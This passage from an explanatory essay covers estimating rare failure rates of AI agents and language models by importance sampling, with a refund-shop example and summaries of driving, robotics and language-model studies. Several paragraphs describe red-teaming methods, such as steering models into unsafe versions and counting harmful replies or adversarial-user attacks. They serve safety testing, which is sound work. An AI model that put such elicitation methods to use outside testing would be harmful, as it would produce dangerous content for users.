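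| 31 February reply | 0.0000001 | 200 | 0.0000005 | 190 | 0.000095 |

The agent fails in 325 of the 1,000 tests, but the weighted total of these failures is 2.6, which gives the correct estimate of 0.26% for the failure rate in use. The typical relative error of this estimate is about 11%. An estimate from 1,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic would have a typical relative error of about 62%, and 7% of such samples would contain no failures. Matching the accuracy of the weighted estimate would take about 32,000 random requests.

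The shop can also correct p later without running the tests again. If it learns that the 31 February reply is 1,000 times more common than it thought, it multiplies that weight by 1,000 and gets 950 failures a year. If it had excluded the reply, it would have no failures to reweight. The search may also include the broken records, whose weight is zero, though this wastes some tests.

The method gives the right answer on average only if q covers every configuration in which the agent really fails. Suppose the harsh distribution includes shared names in just one test in 10,000. Then 90% of batches of 1,000 tests contain none, and the shop's estimate is near 0.1%. In the remaining batches, a single failure over a shared name counts as 40 failures and raises the estimate to more than 4%. The average over many batches is still correct, but a shop that runs one batch will probably be falsely reassured.

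### Weak agents as guides to strong ones

A tester therefore has to know roughly where an agent fails before the tests begin. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this problem by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail much more often and often in ways related to the finished agent's failures. They trained a network on those earlier failures to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition, then used its predictions to choose tests for the finished agent.

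One agent drove a simulated racing car, and the tester could vary the shape of the track. The other controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing from different starting postures. The typical body-control agent fell once in 110,000 attempts, after about 300,000 attempts in training. Random testing with as many attempts as in training would have missed the problem about 6.5% of the time, and testers usually run far fewer. In the median case, the guided search found a failure with 198 times fewer attempts than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the body.

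Uesato and colleagues also tested how many attempts each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For the car, importance sampling needed 750 attempts and random testing needed 11,000. For the body, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. The gains were smaller because measuring a rate is harder than finding one failure, since the tests have to cover all the common ways of failing.

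When the goal is to measure the overall failure rate, the best share of tests for each configuration is proportional to p × √f. In the refund shop, timeouts would get 64% of the tests and shared names 36%. Shared names cause more failures, but timeouts would get more tests because a low failure rate takes more tests to measure well. The 31 February reply would get about one test in 70,000. The shop would therefore learn almost nothing about its rarest failures from these tests and needs a separate search for them.

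An accurate failure rate also lets a tester compare agents, which a single failure does not. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of the body-control agent. After 500,000 random attempts, 36 versions had never failed, so the testers could not rank them from those results. Using the guided estimates, they found a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method used by Uesato and colleagues depends on the weak agents failing in similar ways to the strong one. If the predictor's training data lacks a kind of failure, the search will test for it too rarely and will usually underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues also kept every starting condition within the distribution the environment defines, so their method can weight the conditions in that distribution but cannot test any outside it.

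### A highway with learned drivers

The simulator's designers had chosen the distributions for the tracks and postures, but a tester has to estimate the distribution of real traffic. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, estimated one from videos of a California highway. They trained several networks to imitate the recorded drivers and treated the differences between the networks as the range of human driving styles. They then tested a self-driving system alongside five of these simulated drivers on a two-kilometre stretch of simulated road.

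The search draws a batch of situations, keeps those that come closest to a crash, shifts its sampling distribution towards them, and repeats. In the distribution it learned, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

Weighted sampling sometimes improved precision only modestly. For the rarest events in one experiment, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of random runs gave 20 per million with a standard error of 14.1, and 1.3 million random runs gave 12.4 with a standard error of 3.1, so all three estimates agree within their uncertainty. Under three less strict definitions of danger, the weighted estimates were 12% to 19% below those from the large random sample. This may be chance, but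 poor coverage would also produce such a gap.

O'Kelly and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from the learned drivers, partly to keep the weights stable and partly to keep the driving humanlike. Weighting therefore did not remove the need for a plausibility limit. In the follow-up *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied the approach to OpenPilot, a commercial driving system, and ranked its failures by importance.

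### From a small test to a large deployment

Another difficulty is that a language model can reply differently each time it gets the same request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this randomness to predict failures that a small test would miss. For each test request, they estimate the probability that it triggers the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled reply shows it. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of requests.

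Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a bad reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. The method assumes that it keeps falling by a third each time the requests become ten times rarer. One request in 10,000 should then have at least a 1 in 460 chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 1 in 60 chance. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest values in the test set so that this pattern becomes straight, then fit a line through them.

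One test of forecasts for requests about dangerous substances used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts give only a rough idea of the scale of danger, and they do not identify the request that will cause trouble.

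Jones and colleagues contrast this with searches that optimise for a behaviour. Such searches can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can miss behaviours by looking in the wrong place. But their forecasts assume that test and real requests come from the same source, and they did not study what happens when the source changes.

Newer work estimates single probabilities more precisely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered once with its most likely words, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 tries. They then built unsafe versions of each model by altering its internal activations, sampled replies from those versions, and weighted each reply by how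 likely the original model was to write it. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

In the refund shop, such a method would estimate f for one configuration, and the shop would still need to know p. Estimating f matters even for ordinary requests, where the example assumed that the agent never fails. A failure rate of one in 10,000 on these requests would add 976 failures a year, about as many as the 31 February reply causes on the high estimate. A tester who searches only plausible configurations could also miss these failures by running each configuration only a few times.

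Longer replies make the weights unstable because a reply's weight is the product of a ratio for each word fragment. If the ratio is 1.05 at every fragment, the weight is about 130 after 100 fragments and about 10²¹ after 1,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the unsafe version to produce the failure more often while limiting how far it drifts from the original. For failures rarer than one in ten million, they report an average gain of more than 800 times over plain sampling, including the compute used for training. They tested artificial events that could be checked, such as whether certain words appear, on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid training a second model by sampling from the original and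 repeatedly shifting compute towards partly written replies that seem closer to the failure.

### When nobody knows the odds

These methods work best on an agent's own randomness, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes. Nobody has such probabilities for the world around the agent. If the model of that world gives a situation zero probability, failures there add nothing to the estimate, however often the search finds them. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a highway without pedestrians, so no weighting could have added the San Francisco collision to their estimate. They state that the probability of a crash is meaningful only if testers can estimate the underlying distribution.

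A new deployment often has no usable data. Suppose the refund shop opens in a country where a few surnames are very common, and shared names turn up ten times as often. At ten million requests a year, failures from shared names would rise from 16,000 to 160,000, though the agent hasn't changed. A forecast based on the first country's logs would have been precise but ten times too low.

One response is to report the result for a range of assumptions. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a model breaks its safety rules when a chosen fraction of users is trying to make it do so, and leaves that fraction adjustable. The refund shop could do the same with fraudsters who create shared names on purpose. Failures from shared names would rise from 16,000 to about 20,000 a year if these fraudsters made one in 1,000 requests, and to about 56,000 if they made one in 100. The shop would still have to decide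 which fraction to prepare for, but it could see how much the number of failures depends on that choice.

An agent can also make a failure more likely through its own behaviour. Suppose the payment service slows down under heavy use, and the agent repeats every call that times out. The extra calls cause more timeouts, perhaps 5% of requests instead of 2%, which would raise the resulting failures from 10,000 to 25,000 a year. An estimate based on logs from employees who waited before trying again, or from an earlier version of the agent, would miss this increase.

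O'Kelly and colleagues note that recordings of human traffic do not show how people behave around self-driving cars. In San Francisco, a self-driving taxi's own collision created the situation in which it had to choose between staying still and pulling over. A tool-using agent likewise creates many of its later situations during a long task, so a tester has to let it run and cannot just give it states from another agent's records.

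Developers can collect some of the missing data during use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability seen so far and forecasting how long a deployment can continue at low risk. The refund shop could start with 10,000 requests and expand in stages. A kind of failure that did not appear in those requests could still occur up to 3,000 times a year at full volume, so the shop would need to keep monitoring as it expanded. Measuring during use is riskier for a robotaxi, whose first recorded failure may be an injury, than for the shop, which can usually repay a customer after a mistake.
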